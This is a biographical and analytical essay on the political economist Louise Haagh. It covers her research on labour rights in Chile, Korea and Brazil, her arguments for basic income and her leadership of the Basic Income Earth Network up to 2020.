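# Louise Haagh: Political Economist of Labour, Welfare and Basic Income

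## Chile, Oxford and the study of labour rights, 1989–2002

Louise Haagh is a Danish-British political economist and a professor of politics at the University of York, in England. She studies labour markets, welfare states and basic income, which is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. Many writers call it universal basic income, or UBI. In 2014 Haagh became co-chair of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and advocates. She was its sole chair from 2017 to 2020 and has been Chair Emeritus since. Through the 1990s she worked on trade unions, training and insecure jobs in Chile, and her later case for basic income starts from her conclusions from that work.

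According to the *Biography* page of her website, Haagh grew up in Denmark, spent several years of her youth in Latin America and took part in social and labour movements, which drew her to the politics of development. She finished a degree in international relations at the London School of Economics in 1989 and an MA at the University of London's Institute of Latin American Studies in 1990. She then went to Chile, where an elected government had just replaced a military one. Her *Curriculum vitae* lists posts as a research associate at two institutes in Santiago, the Centro de Estudios Sociales (1991–92) and the Centro de Estudios de la Realidad Contemporánea (1992). In 1992 she also worked in the city as an organiser for the Danish Social Democratic Party, and a Danish union, Handelsarbejderforbundet, contracted her to organise trade-union education.

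Haagh received her doctorate in politics from Oxford in 1998, where she studied at St Antony's College and wrote her thesis on the return to democracy, labour relations and skills in Chile. She stayed at the college on a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship until 2001, when she became a lecturer at York.

### What Pinochet left behind

General Augusto Pinochet's military government ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990 and rebuilt the economy around free markets. Its main labour measure was the Labour Plan of 1979, the core of which is still in force, according to Fundación SOL (2025), a Chilean research foundation. The Plan let employers replace strikers, so a strike need not stop production. This remained lawful until 2016. IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions, lists further rules that keep Chilean unions weak. Unions bargain only at company level. Several unions can compete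 within a company, and groups of workers can negotiate outside all of them. Strikes are lawful only during collective bargaining.

Union membership is a rough measure of the result. According to Fundación SOL, private-sector membership peaked at 39.5 per cent of workers in 1971. Rodriguez and Gomez, in *HRM in Chile*, give a national rate of 21.2 per cent in 1990 and 14.8 per cent in 2007. Because the 1971 figure covers only the private sector, the gap between it and the later figures does not exactly measure the dictatorship's effect. But the national rate fell by almost a third during the first seventeen years of elected government, even though workers had regained the vote, free parties and a friendlier ministry of labour.

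Haagh set this puzzle against the British sociologist T. H. Marshall's account of how citizenship develops. In lectures in 1949, Marshall divided citizenship into three kinds of rights and linked each to a century of English history. Civil rights (personal liberty, property, contract and a fair hearing in court) came in the eighteenth century. Political rights, above all the vote, spread in the nineteenth, and social rights, such as schooling and a decent minimum of welfare, came in the twentieth. Each kind helped bring about the next, since people who could speak and associate freely could campaign for the vote, and voters could elect governments that built schools and paid pensions. Drawing on this account, scholars of democratisation often expected social rights to follow once a country had secured political ones.

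Haagh argued that Chile broke the sequence. In an essay that BIEN published for its thirtieth anniversary in 2016, she wrote that the country deepened political rights after 1990, but social rights did not deepen as expected because workers lacked economic rights. By these she meant the protections and organisations that give workers some power over their working lives. European workers had built up such power, largely through unions, while their welfare states were forming. Marshall had noticed this himself, and called what unions won through collective bargaining a kind of "industrial citizenship".

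Chile had once had many of these economic rights, with nearly two in five private-sector workers in unions in 1971, but the military government took those rights away. This complicates the idea that Chile had missed a stage. Haagh's claim therefore holds up better as an account of what an elected government needs to extend social rights than as a claim that countries must pass through stages in a fixed order.

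### From insecure work to weak citizenship

Chilean workers lacked what Haagh calls occupational citizenship, the rights and institutions that give workers a secure standing in their occupation, such as training, representation and income between jobs. She worked out the concept during her doctorate in the mid-1990s and developed it in her fellowship. She was responding to a contradiction she saw in liberal economic theory. Under that theory, workers should move readily to the jobs where they are most productive, but moving takes money to live on and often some retraining, and the Chilean reforms provided little of either.

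Haagh's explanation begins with bargaining power. A union that can bargain only with one firm, against rival unions and under threat of replacement, has little say over dismissals or hours. Each worker in effect faces the employer alone, in what Haagh calls an "atomised" labour market. Unemployment insurance might have made up for this, but Chile organised it individually, so workers' cover depended mainly on their own contributions. A worker who sets aside 3 per cent of wages will have saved about eleven days' pay after a full year of work. Someone on short contracts will seldom work the full year and will need the money more often. Haagh judged the state's subsidy too small to close this gap, which left the people most exposed to unemployment with the least protection.

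Insecurity then discourages training. Employers who expect staff to be gone within months will not spend much on teaching them. Workers have just as little reason to pay for a course, because they would have no income while studying and no assurance that the next employer would value the certificate. Firms come to organise production around low-skilled workers on low pay, who then have even less to spend on insurance or learning. Haagh called the outcome a low-wage, low-skill equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because nobody gains by being the only one to change, since a firm that trains its workers loses them to firms that do not.

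The last link runs from the workplace to politics. Haagh held that workers in this position lose effective citizenship in the country at large. They can vote, but they have no strong organisation to press their demands between elections, and at work they depend on an employer's goodwill. This is the hardest link to test. Chileans have since influenced parties without strong unions behind them. *Associational Power and Labor Reform in Chile* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2020) recounts how the protests of 2011 pushed the centre-left parties into a broader coalition with a far more ambitious programme. The outcome of that programme bears on her argument about reform.

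Haagh's evidence came partly from surveys of Chilean workers, which the University of York's impact case study *Putting basic income on the international policy agenda* dates to 1992–95. British universities write such case studies to set out the effects of their research outside academia, for a national assessment that influences their funding. The surveys covered how precarious workers' situations were and which institutions gave them any power. Because the fieldwork began in 1992, it could describe insecurity under the elected governments but could not by itself show that Pinochet's laws had caused it. For that step, Haagh relied on the history of the institutions.

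Haagh set out her argument about skills in *Training Policy and the Property Rights of Labour in Chile (1990–1997)* (1999), an article in the *Journal of Latin American Studies*. The new governments ran training schemes for young people and for women who headed households, but she judged that their training and employment policies had largely failed to develop either skills or occupational citizenship. She traced the failure to two legacies of the dictatorship, weak markets in skill and weak "property rights of labour", her term for workers' claims on their jobs and skills. If she was right, more courses would do little good while trainees returned to the same insecure jobs.

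Poor schools could also produce this pattern, as could an economy that sells copper and fruit and needs few skilled workers. It is hard to tell from a study of one country which cause mattered most. The problem has lasted. OECD (2018) found that 56 per cent of Chilean workers suffered from job strain, meaning heavy demands with few resources to meet them, against an average of 41 per cent across its member countries. It advised extending unemployment benefits to more people and improving training and job placement. Haagh had described gaps in these areas two decades earlier, though their persistence does not prove her account of how they arose.

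### Why elected governments left the rules standing

The Concertación, the centre-left coalition that governed Chile from 1990, had promised to strengthen labour. After nearly a decade of civilian rule, Barrett concluded in *Labour Policy, Labour-Business Relations, and the Transition to Democracy in Chile* that it had not succeeded, and that the new democracy rested on a profound imbalance of power between capital and labour.

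Haagh explained why in "The Emperor's New Clothes", a 2002 article on the labour reforms of 1990 to 2001. She traced the legal debates through ministry memoranda, Senate papers and submissions from the union and employers' confederations. She argued that labour reform helped to legitimise the new regime by signalling a break with the dictatorship, while leaving the liberal economy intact. The timidity of the first reforms then shaped the later ones because each new debate started from the previous settlement, a pattern political scientists call path dependence. On this reading, labour reform helped to consolidate political democracy but slowed social democratisation, and the first effect partly depended on the second.

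In the conclusion to her book of the same year, *Citizenship, Labour Markets and Democratization* (2002), Haagh widens the argument with the political scientist J. Samuel Valenzuela's idea that early confrontations set precedents for a new democracy. Chile went through these confrontations quickly, and they made democracy safer while limiting later social reform. Haagh adds that people develop their abilities slowly and with deliberate effort, whereas the market reforms had left short-term relationships and a state that had withdrawn from planning. Occupational citizenship was hard to build in Chile because it needed the long time horizons that the reforms had removed.

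A shortage of votes is a simpler explanation for the limits of reform in the 1990s, but it cannot be the full one. Pinochet's constitution gave appointed members seats in the Senate, where they helped the right resist reform. Michelle Bachelet's second government offers something close to a test, because her coalition won the presidency and majorities in both chambers in December 2013. Employers lost the power to replace strikers in 2016, but the reform still failed to repeal the central pillars of the Labour Plan, according to the Marxist Sociology Blog. The blog attributes this to how well employers and workers were organised. Haagh's emphasis is different, but the two explanations are hard to separate because she includes weak unions among the things that the early settlement preserved.

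Robert Gwynne reviewed the book in the *Journal of Latin American Studies* (2005), and specialists in Chilean labour still cite it. Durán-Palma and López (2014) name it among the works behind their finding that labour rights in Chile remained limited after four rounds of reform, in 1990, 1993, 2001 and 2006. They accept that the reforms encouraged pluralism and improved protection for the most vulnerable, but suggest that the "Chilean miracle" of rapid growth owed much to a legal framework that put workers and unions at a disadvantage. This is in tension with Haagh's emphasis on the economic cost of insecure work, though both claims can be true, since an economy can grow for years with many of its workers stuck in low-skill jobs. But growth gave ministers a reason to leave the rules alone, and any account of their caution has to consider this.

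### Friedman's two ideas

Haagh first learned of basic income in Brazil in 2001, and only afterwards drew a lesson about the politics of basic income from Chile. The lesson concerns Milton Friedman, the American economist she describes as indirectly the architect of Chile's economic experiment. Friedman wanted free markets, but he also wanted a guaranteed minimum in the form of a negative income tax, under which the tax office pays people whose income is below a certain level. If the guarantee is 400 a month and the payment falls by half of what a person earns, someone who earns nothing receives 400 and someone who earns 300 receives 250. Friedman meant the minimum to reach people in need "regardless of the reasons for their need", and to do little harm to their independence or their incentive to work.

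In theory the two ideas complement each other, since people can take the risks of a free market more easily when they have basic rights outside it. But in Chile the government freed the market and weakened the unions without establishing such rights. Individual insurance served as a substitute, with the weaknesses already described.

Haagh argues that even a simple cash guarantee depends on complex institutions and political agreement, and that people agree to universal rights more readily where they are used to cooperating in everyday institutions. Rapid liberalisation unsettles those institutions and so weakens the support that the guarantee needs. Where inequality is high and public finances are weak, she expects voters to keep preferring conditional benefits targeted at the poor.

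A defender of Friedman could reply that Chile shows only that a dictatorship adopted half of his programme, and that an elected government might have adopted both halves. One case cannot rule that out, but the reply does not refute Haagh's narrower point that insecurity strengthens the moral case for a basic income and can also destroy the political support for introducing one.

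## York, research in Korea and Brazil, and the turn to basic income, 1998–2013

Haagh started at York as a lecturer in 2001 and became a Reader, the British rank just below professor, in 2013. She still held that title in February 2017, when Coelho (2017) reported her views for BIEN's news pages. By November 2019 she was a professor.

Haagh had already begun to study countries other than Chile when she arrived in York. She started research on South Korea in 1998 and on Brazil a few years later. In Brazil she came across basic income, which she has argued for ever since.

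### Korea after the 1997 crisis

Late in 1997 South Korea ran short of foreign currency and took an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund. Early the next year the government made it easier for firms to lay off staff. According to the University of York, Haagh surveyed Korean workers between 1998 and 2002 on the same themes as in Chile. She spent 1999–2000 as a visiting fellow at Yonsei University in Seoul. In May 2000 the World Bank, the Korean Ministry of Labour and the Korea Labor Institute consulted her on Korea's social policy options after the crisis, according to her curriculum vitae.

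Two book chapters followed. In "The Challenge of Labour Reform in Korea" (2001), for a volume that grew out of the Seoul consultation, Haagh compared approaches to what she called market enhancement, including Denmark's. Danish firms had also had to adapt to outside pressure, but job rotation, sabbatical leave and apprenticeships open to the long-term unemployed helped them do so. The comparison was pointed because Korea had just made dismissal easier. Haagh later cited the chapter in *Developmental Freedom and Social Order* (2007) as a source on Danish apprenticeships and on the coordinated wage bargaining that went with low inflation in Scandinavia in the 1990s. Her other chapter, "The Free Labour Market and Korea's 1997 Financial Crisis" (2004), appeared in a book comparing the Korean crisis with Brazil's.

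Haagh and Maria Cook generalised from these countries in *Occupational Rights and New Employment Regimes in Emergent Economies* (2005). Liberalisation in the 1980s and 1990s had made people change jobs more often and less predictably, and blurred the line between formal and informal work. Rights tied to a single workplace do little for people who change jobs often. Haagh and Cook concluded that it no longer made sense to treat employment problems as problems of a particular workplace.

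### Basic income as a support for workers' rights

In the summer of 2001, while studying workers' rights in São Paulo, Haagh met Eduardo Suplicy, a Workers' Party senator who led the campaign for a basic income in Brazil. She recalls an evening at his home that ended only when he was satisfied that she understood the reasons for the idea and the path towards it. Suplicy took a gradual approach, presenting each extension of Brazil's targeted cash grants as a step towards a payment for all.

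Brazil's Congress passed a basic income law soon afterwards, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it on 8 January 2004. As Suplicy explains in *The Citizen's Basic Income to Build Democracy and Justice*, the law gives everyone a right to the same amount, which must be enough for basic needs but also take account of the country's development and finances. The government introduces the payment gradually, at its own discretion, and the law sets no date for completing it.

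Basic income appealed to Haagh because it filled part of the gap she had identified in Chile. A regular income that did not depend on the employer would let workers retrain or hold out for a better job, though it would not give them a union or a training system. She therefore called basic income necessary but not sufficient for people to control their lives. She also thought it natural for a workers' party to propose it.

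At the BIEN congress in Geneva in 2002, Haagh was surprised to find basic income and the labour movement at odds. She put much of the blame on academic supporters, who argued for the proposal in abstract and idealistic terms. But she shares one of the labour movement's worries, that people will see a basic income as compensation for other rights they have lost, or as something to trade for them.

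### What is wrong with individual insurance

In *Equality and Income Security in Market Economies* (2006), Haagh compared Chile, Brazil and Korea and examined unemployment insurance, the obvious alternative to a basic income for people between jobs. She objected to the way market reformers in many developing economies had divided support between insurance for people in the mainstream economy and relief for the poor. People in unstable jobs qualify for neither, because they earn too much for relief and work too irregularly for insurance.

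Chile came closest to the reformers' ideal with the individual savings accounts it introduced in 2002. Haagh argued that workers in insecure jobs in effect subsidised those in secure ones, because they paid contributions but never held a job long enough to qualify for a payout. Brazil and Korea had modified the model. Both combined fairly high average cover with benefits linked to past earnings, and Haagh credited governments that treated income security as part of economic development. She did not think insurance was inherently wrong. She thought it worked better in more cohesive economies, including such different countries as Denmark and Barbados, and she carried out a survey in Barbados in 2008.

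Later research on the Chilean scheme supports her on coverage. Sehnbruch, Carranza and Prieto analysed the scheme's administrative records in *The Political Economy of Unemployment Insurance based on Individual Savings Accounts* and concluded that it covered only a small proportion of the unemployed. Reyes, Van Ours and Vodopivec, however, summarising their 2010 study for VoxEU, reported strong support for the idea that savings accounts improve work incentives, since people drawing on their own money have a reason to find work sooner. Both findings can be true, because an account can encourage its holder to look for work while doing nothing for someone who never built one up.

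In 2007 Haagh extended the comparison to about thirty countries. She scored each country's unemployment insurance on how much of the wage it replaced, how it distributed the money and how long it lasted. She then calculated how far apart each pair of countries was by squaring the difference on each score and adding up the results. Chile and the United Kingdom were only 2 apart, Brazil and South Korea 12, and Denmark and the United Kingdom 4,680. Haagh thought Britain's public system and Chile's private accounts had much the same results, because in both countries anyone with a mortgage and a modest wage had to take the next job available.

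She then left out the length of cover and added union membership and income inequality. The distance between Brazil and Korea grew to 871, and Chile fell into a group of its own. The distances depend on how she scored and scaled each feature, so the groupings deserve more attention. Generous insurance went with strong unions and equal incomes, but this kind of comparison cannot show which came first.

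Haagh argued that job security and insurance break down together, using Britain as her example. As jobs became less secure, private insurers found it too risky to cover them, while the state almost merged its insurance with basic assistance. More people then depended on one low benefit, paid for by taxpayers who did not expect to use it. Those taxpayers began to ask whether claimants were really looking for work, and governments responded by policing claimants. On this account, insecure work leads to strict benefit rules, which do little to make work more secure.

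### Developmental freedom

Haagh set these comparisons within a theory of what economic security is for. In 2007 Haagh defined developmental freedom as control over one's working life as a whole, including the freedom to connect one choice to the next and to build on experience. A person who chooses six unrelated jobs in three years may gain very little of this freedom.

Her starting point was the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that people take more pleasure in an activity as they become better at it. He called this the Aristotelian principle. Haagh argued that if Rawls was right, people need institutions that let them get better at things over many years, and that he had never spelled these out. She named three:

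- a basic income with no work test or means test;
- free public services good enough to compare with private ones;
- occupation stability, meaning lines of work that last and in which people can progress.

Most supporters of basic income concentrated on the first. Philippe Van Parijs, the Belgian philosopher whose *Real Freedom for All* (1995) is the best-known defence of basic income, treated jobs as assets that a fair society could in principle auction, because jobs "do not stick to people the way talents do". Haagh replied that jobs often do stick to people, since workers develop their talents in stable jobs. Nurses who lose a post after fifteen years, for example, lose both their salary and the setting in which they developed their skills.

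She was harder on Stuart White, a British political theorist who would withdraw subsistence from people who refuse to work. Haagh imagined Sally, a landscape gardener who loses her job when she moves house. The only job she is offered is mowing lawns ten kilometres away. Sally would rather spend time with her child, build up a reputation locally and apply for a grant to turn a common field into a park. Under White's rules, she would be treated as avoiding work. Haagh argued that no official can know Sally's motives as well as she does, and that society already accepts this reasoning when it lets entrepreneurs take risks on their own judgement. The example favours Haagh's argument because Sally has a plan and a partner with an income. White's case is strongest against people who have no such plan, and Haagh relied on her belief that there are few of them.

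Her theory also has a drawback, which she acknowledged. For training to lead to a career, someone has to limit the number of places and turn applicants away. She reported that 40 per cent of young people in Denmark entered an apprenticeship contract, compared with less than 4 per cent in Britain, and that the Danish system matched places to employment trends. Haagh wanted the public to deliberate over such limits. Established trades usually have more influence over such decisions than the people trying to enter them, and she said little about how outsiders would be heard.

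She also warned against funding a basic income with money taken from public services. If parents had to spend the grant on schools and child care, it would become part of the trade-off between work and family that it was supposed to ease. She thought a basic income would have to be small and phased in slowly to avoid this.

### Security and the motive to work in São Paulo

Haagh's 2011 article in *World Development*, *Working Life, Well-Being and Welfare Reform*, examined whether a secure income makes people work less. It drew on surveys of "two urban constituencies" in São Paulo, whose respondents she describes elsewhere as residents of poor and middle-income districts. She found that income security supported the Aristotelian motive of working to develop oneself, but that the strength of the link depended on labour market institutions and on the opportunities people had.

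The dates of the fieldwork are uncertain. Haagh recalls carrying out the district survey at the time she met Suplicy in 2001, but the University of York dates her Brazilian surveys to 2002–06. The work may have run over several years, since she held a research post at the University of São Paulo in 2003.

Haagh had already published some figures in 2007 from a survey of job-seekers in the city, which may have been part of the same fieldwork. When asked about the best direction for a working life, 75 per cent preferred personal growth through connected activities to high pay or to stability for its own sake. Among people in stable employment, 60 per cent ranked challenging work above a high or stable income, compared with 38 per cent of those whose jobs lasted less than a year. The preference for challenge was stronger still among people with both stable employment and insurance. Among respondents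 with little schooling and insecure work, 58 per cent wanted training, compared with 26 per cent of those in secure work. Haagh concluded that both groups wanted to develop and differed mainly in what they needed in order to do so.

Her reading is plausible, but a survey that questions people once can show only that security and ambition go together, not that security produces ambition. People who care about challenging work may be better at finding and keeping stable jobs, and schooling may contribute to both ambition and security. Respondents also tend to describe their motives more favourably to an interviewer than their behaviour would suggest. Haagh gave no sample size with the 2007 figures, so the margin of error is unknown. The University of York nevertheless credits her research with showing that claims that unconditional income weakens the incentive to work are "unreliable". Her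 surveys give reasons to doubt those claims, but testing them would require following people whose income changed for reasons outside their control.

In 2012 the Brazilian government expanded Bolsa Família, its cash programme for poor families. Families whose monthly income per head, including existing benefits, was below the extreme-poverty line of 70 reais received a top-up to reach it. In *Cash Transfers and Productive Inclusion*, Best, Lobel and Neto (2026) used families just above the line, who got no top-up, as a comparison group. They used a difference-in-differences design, measuring how employment changed in each group after the reform and attributing the difference to the top-up, on the assumption that employment would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Their records covered about 80 million people a year.

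Employment rose by 4.8 per cent and total earnings by 5 per cent, even though the top-up was means-tested so that families lost a real of benefit for each extra real of income. A basic income would not carry that penalty, since people keep it when they earn. If extremely poor Brazilians worked more despite the penalty, the fear that a secure income would make them idle looks weak.

The study gives less support to Haagh's explanation. Best and colleagues found that hospital admissions fell by 8 per cent and deaths by 14 per cent, and that families spent about 50 per cent more on medicine. They argue that people became well enough to work, whereas Haagh argues that security lets people pursue work they find worthwhile, which the study did not measure. Best and colleagues also note that cash transfers tend to reduce work in high-income countries, where few people are too ill or hungry to hold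 a job. The Brazilian result is therefore a poor guide to what a basic income would do in Denmark or Britain.

### Control over time and two kinds of capitalism

By 2011 Haagh had turned to those richer countries. In *Basic Income, Social Democracy and Control over Time* (2011) she criticised a common argument for basic income, that it would give people control over their time because they could afford to work less. She argued that this relied too heavily on one institution. A father who wants to cut his hours while his children are small needs money, but also an occupation that offers part-time work and a right to return to full-time work later. She argued that social democracies were the best place to introduce a basic income because they had used social insurance and related institutions to spread this kind of stability more equally.

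This reversed the view, common on both left and right, that basic income was a simple libertarian replacement for the welfare state. Haagh later wrote in *Basic income is not a radical alternative* that she had argued in the article against seeing basic income as in conflict with established welfare states. On her account, though, the countries best suited to a basic income are those whose citizens already have the most security, and they may see the least need for it.

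In *Democracy, Public Finance, and Property Rights in Economic Stability* (2012), Haagh proposed that people should have something like a property right in economic stability. Owners of wealth can count on an income when they lack work, and she wanted to give everyone a comparable claim, grounded in common ownership and control of resources. She contrasted "horizontal" with "hierarchical" capitalism. In the horizontal type, which she associated with the Nordic countries, most people pay into and use the same services and insurance. In the hierarchical type, which she associated with English-speaking countries and Latin America, public support consists of transfers from one class to another. According to the University of York's summary, she found that horizontal economies did better at giving people stable economic incentives, and that progressive taxes, universal entitlements and low inequality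 together gave a welfare system both funding and public consent.

The contrast helps explain why a benefit used only by the poor attracts suspicion, but it is less useful for Latin America because it groups the whole region together. Haagh's 2006 case against insurance had depended on the difference between Chile and Brazil, and her 2007 scores put Brazil's scheme close to Canada's and Korea's and far from Chile's. The Nordic countries are also small and rich, with a long history of strong unions, so it is hard to say how much of their success another country could achieve by copying their taxes and benefits.

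### Advice to governments, 2008–2013

International bodies had begun to ask for Haagh's advice. In 2008 the World Bank commissioned a technical report from her for a meeting of ministers from the Americas. In April 2010 she briefed staff of the National Council of Welfare, which advised the Canadian government on poverty, in Ottawa. The Council published *The Dollars and Sense of Solving Poverty* in autumn 2011.

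The claim that she influenced this report comes from the University of York's impact case study. York says she made "a major contribution" to the report and, through it, to public debate in Canada. It cites the Council's executive director, who credited her with persuading members who had been unaware of basic income or even hostile to it. The director was present, so the testimony carries weight on what happened inside the Council. The evidence that she influenced public debate is weaker. York points to prominent Canadians who later praised the report and its attention to basic income, but their praise does not show that Haagh or the Council changed their minds. York also gathered the testimony itself, for an assessment that affects its funding, so it had a reason to present her influence as strongly as possible.

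In June 2010 Haagh met President Lula at his São Paulo office on behalf of BIEN's executive committee to discuss how Brazil might put its 2004 law into practice. The meeting had no obvious effect, as Brazil's next large change to its cash benefits, in 2012, was the means-tested top-up.

Her influence is easier to trace in her work for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. From 2010 to 2013 she was one of six academic experts who, with four NGO representatives, drew up proposals for its guide *Living in Dignity in the 21st Century* (2013). The guide urged states to seriously consider a universal basic income within a system of progressive public finance. York attributes two of the six "pillars" of its recommendations, equal access to financial resources and the rebuilding of progressive public finance, directly to Haagh's research, and notes that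 the passage on basic income cites her 2011 article on control over time. The citation shows that Haagh, who is also one of the guide's listed authors, brought her ideas into an official document, but it is not evidence that governments adopted them.

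## Leading the Basic Income Earth Network, 2014–2020

While advising the Council of Europe, Haagh took on more work within the basic income movement. In 2011 she became joint editor-in-chief of *Basic Income Studies*, an academic journal linked to BIEN, according to her University of York staff page, *Professor Louise Haagh*. By 2014 she was one of BIEN's regional coordinators, and that June its members elected her co-chair.

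### From a Belgian conference to a worldwide network

Van Parijs recalls that the idea of an unconditional income for all came to him in December 1982, as a way to deal with lasting unemployment without relying on endless growth. He assumed that others must have had the same idea and searched for them by letter. With tips from colleagues, he found a Dutch union leader, a Swedish aristocrat living on Capri and the editor of a French magazine, among others. The search led to a first conference in the Belgian town of Louvain-la-Neuve in September 1986, where sixty people agreed to form the Basic Income European Network (BIEN). It published a newsletter and held a congress every two years.

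By the early 2000s many of BIEN's members lived outside Europe, and some of them campaigned for a worldwide network. Van Parijs opposed this because he thought BIEN had too few people even for Europe, and that a basic income made sense only in countries with a developed welfare state. Cheap email overcame the first objection, and Brazil's basic income law of January 2004 satisfied him on the second. At the Barcelona congress that September, BIEN changed "European" in its name to "Earth". Haagh later argued that social democracies were the best place to introduce a basic income, which is a milder form of Van Parijs's second objection.

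BIEN organises congresses, publishes news and research, and recognises national affiliates. It describes its mission as educational and commits to neutrality among arguments for and against basic income. Volunteers run it. The executive committee meets online about once a month and decides by consensus or vote. The chair leads the committee, usually presides over the General Assembly of members, and responds to the press, but cannot change anything without the committee's agreement and, on larger matters, the assembly's.

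Haagh shared the post with Karl Widerquist, an American political philosopher. They stood unopposed in Montreal on 29 June 2014 and won by acclamation. According to the minutes of BIEN (2014), 31 of its 226 members attended.

### The Seoul definition

By 2016 basic income was suddenly popular. Switzerland held a national referendum on it that June, and 23.1 per cent voted yes. Governments, charities and companies were starting to use the name for quite different policies. BIEN defined basic income simply as "an income", which left unclear whether a one-off cheque or a food voucher counted.

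Members had proposed two new wordings, one of them Haagh's. At the Seoul congress that July, about thirty people argued over the wording in a workshop that ran into the evening and resumed the next morning. They produced a compromise, which the assembly adopted. The main change was to replace "an income" with "a periodic cash payment". BIEN (2016) reported that some members saw this as a clarification, since most of them had always assumed that the income would be regular and in cash.

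The assembly also spelled out five criteria for a basic income: it is periodic, paid in cash, individual, universal and unconditional. These criteria exclude many schemes, such as the pilot Ontario launched in 2017, which was neither universal nor fully individual because it paid only people on low incomes and adjusted the amount for couples.

The hardest dispute was over the amount. Some participants wanted the definition to require an adequate income, so that governments could not pass off a token payment as a basic income. Others feared that this would rule out small payments that might grow. The assembly left the amount out of the definition and dealt with it in a separate, non-binding resolution. The resolution supported an income high enough, together with social services, to help eliminate material poverty, and opposed replacing services where that would leave disadvantaged people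 worse off.

Haagh missed the assembly, but she had contributed the proposal that the compromise replaced. BIEN's *How basic income became impossible to ignore* (2026) also recounts her warning against losing the network's character as a "very broad church of plural debate". The result still suited her. She had argued since 2007 that a basic income should start small, which the definition allowed, and that it should not take money from public services, which the resolution supported.

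### A legal home and a secret ballot

The Montreal assembly had told the committee to make BIEN a legal entity. Haagh headed the task force, which chose to register BIEN in Belgium as an international non-profit association. The Seoul assembly approved the new statutes unanimously.

The arrangement lasted less than two years. In 2016 BIEN invited Malcolm Torry, the director of a British basic income charity, to join the committee. He looked into its affairs and at first refused. The bank had closed BIEN's account, nobody was properly administering the Belgian entity, and BIEN had been fined for breaking Belgian tax law. Torry later became its unpaid general manager and moved it to Britain. Haagh put the move to the Lisbon assembly in September 2017, and the minutes record 29 votes in favour, none against and one abstention (BIEN, 2017). The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and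 Wales, turned down the first application because of some features of BIEN's web pages, but registered BIEN on 8 February 2018.

When Haagh left office, the committee thanked her for registering BIEN in Belgium and for encouraging the decision to register in Britain. She deserved the thanks for the British decision, though Torry did most of the work. The Belgian registration is an odd achievement to single out given the faults he found, although these lay largely in administration, which was the whole committee's job.

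Haagh was by then sole chair. Widerquist had resigned as co-chair, and on 23 May 2017 the committee approved her appointment. According to BIEN, this was the first time in its 31 years that it had a single chair. (York dates her chairmanship from 2016, a year too early.)

The network also changed how it held elections. In Seoul, members had voted 15 to 11 for anonymous electronic voting. When they reconsidered in Lisbon, they had an estimate of about $1,800 for electronic ballots, and they chose a secret ballot at the assembly with postal votes. Haagh added a rule that candidates must come forward at least a month ahead and have their details published. Members elected her chair in August 2018 in Tampere, Finland, in the first elections under the new system.

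Postal voting mattered because so few members attended assemblies. The secret ballot has had less effect because members had no rival candidates to choose between in 2019 or 2020. In 2019 only the sitting members stood for the three vacant posts, and in 2020 no post had more than one candidate. Members could still reject a sole candidate without their colleagues knowing, but they never did in those two years.

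### Hosting the debate or joining it

As BIEN became more visible, it came under pressure to campaign. BIEN's *Chairs’ report* (2018) takes seriously the argument that the network's reputation could help to win partial schemes, which might lead to a full basic income. But if BIEN put its name to particular campaigns, hosting people who disagreed with them would be harder, and its criticism would carry less weight. British law in any case barred BIEN, as an educational charity, from campaigning politically. Members and affiliates could still campaign in their own names. The committee also discussed helping to set up a separate global campaigning body, but this did not happen.

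By 2020 Haagh's reasons had become more practical. In *Chairs’ report BIEN 2019/2020*, she and Davala pointed to the many new groups that had taken up basic income, some with conflicting aims and some with schemes that did not fit BIEN's definition. They thought it "arguably unrealistic" for BIEN to lead them all. BIEN could offer a place for academics, community organisers and policy-makers to meet, and the credibility to host an informed argument among them.

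Acting as a neutral forum was sensible for a charity with no paid staff, but a forum cannot do much about a government that calls a cut in services a basic income. BIEN was also never quite as neutral as it said, since the Seoul resolution had taken a side on that question. Sarath Davala, Haagh's vice chair and co-author, took a more active line after succeeding her. In the *Report of the Chair and Vice Chair of Basic Income Earth Network* (2021), he and Hilde Latour proposed that BIEN act as "a guardian of the concept" and reported an agreement with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) that listed pilot studies among the possible joint projects.

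### The pandemic and the handover

In 2020 Haagh proposed and led the BIEN Conversations, an online forum where experts and activists from different countries discussed the opportunities and risks that Covid-19 had created for basic income. Emergency cash payments reached about 1.4 billion people in 2020 and 2021, roughly one in six worldwide. Most of these payments did not meet BIEN's criteria for a basic income because they were single payments, went to households rather than individuals, or depended on need or past earnings. They made the case for a secure income easy to understand, but also made it easier to misuse the term "basic income".

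Haagh also led the talks with the Australian and Scottish organisers about the next two congresses. They postponed the Brisbane congress planned for 2020 and put Glasgow first. The Glasgow congress took place online in 2021, and the Brisbane congress followed in 2022.

Meanwhile, members had to decide how often to hold congresses. BIEN had held one every year since 2017, although the Seoul assembly had rejected a commitment to annual congresses. The committee first surveyed members for their reasons for and against each option, which Haagh considered an improvement on yes-or-no votes without reasons. It then held a postal ballot with three choices: every year, every two years, or every two years with regional conferences in between. Members chose every year.

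Haagh decided not to stand again, and on 6 September 2020 the committee thanked her for three terms as co-chair and chair. Davala, who had presented the Indian network's application to join BIEN in 2016, was the only candidate to succeed her. At one meeting, he and Torry had each tried to persuade the other to stand. Members confirmed Davala by postal ballot that month.

### Birmingham, Denmark and Guernsey

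Members could campaign only in their own names, a rule that was hard for Haagh to follow as chair because hosts invited her partly for that role. She was busiest as a public adviser in the first half of 2017, before BIEN became a British charity.

On 12 January she gave evidence to the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee at the University of Birmingham. BIEN lists seven witnesses, and the sharpest division was among supporters of basic income, who used the name for different proposals. Haagh wanted a basic income as part of a set of progressive reforms. Ben Southwood of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted it or a negative income tax to replace most of the existing welfare system. Peter Alcock, a professor of social policy, opposed basic income as "too good to be true" and a distraction from more pressing problems.

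In late May Haagh spoke at the convention of Alternativet, a small green party in the Danish parliament. According to the University of York's *Placing Universal Basic Income on the Agenda*, a later impact case study, she presented her approach to 300 delegates and the party adopted it as official policy the same day, the first Danish party to do so. York cites a statement from the party's social affairs spokesman, who called her speech and leadership "highly effective". He was well placed to judge how delegates received the speech, but parties seldom draft a policy and vote on it in one day, so the proposal was probably on the agenda before she spoke. She had also debated basic income in March with Torsten Gejl, one of the party's MPs, which suggests that the party was already interested. The speech may have helped win the vote without being the reason for it. York adds that she went on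 to advise the party and helped prepare for legislation, but it names no resulting law.

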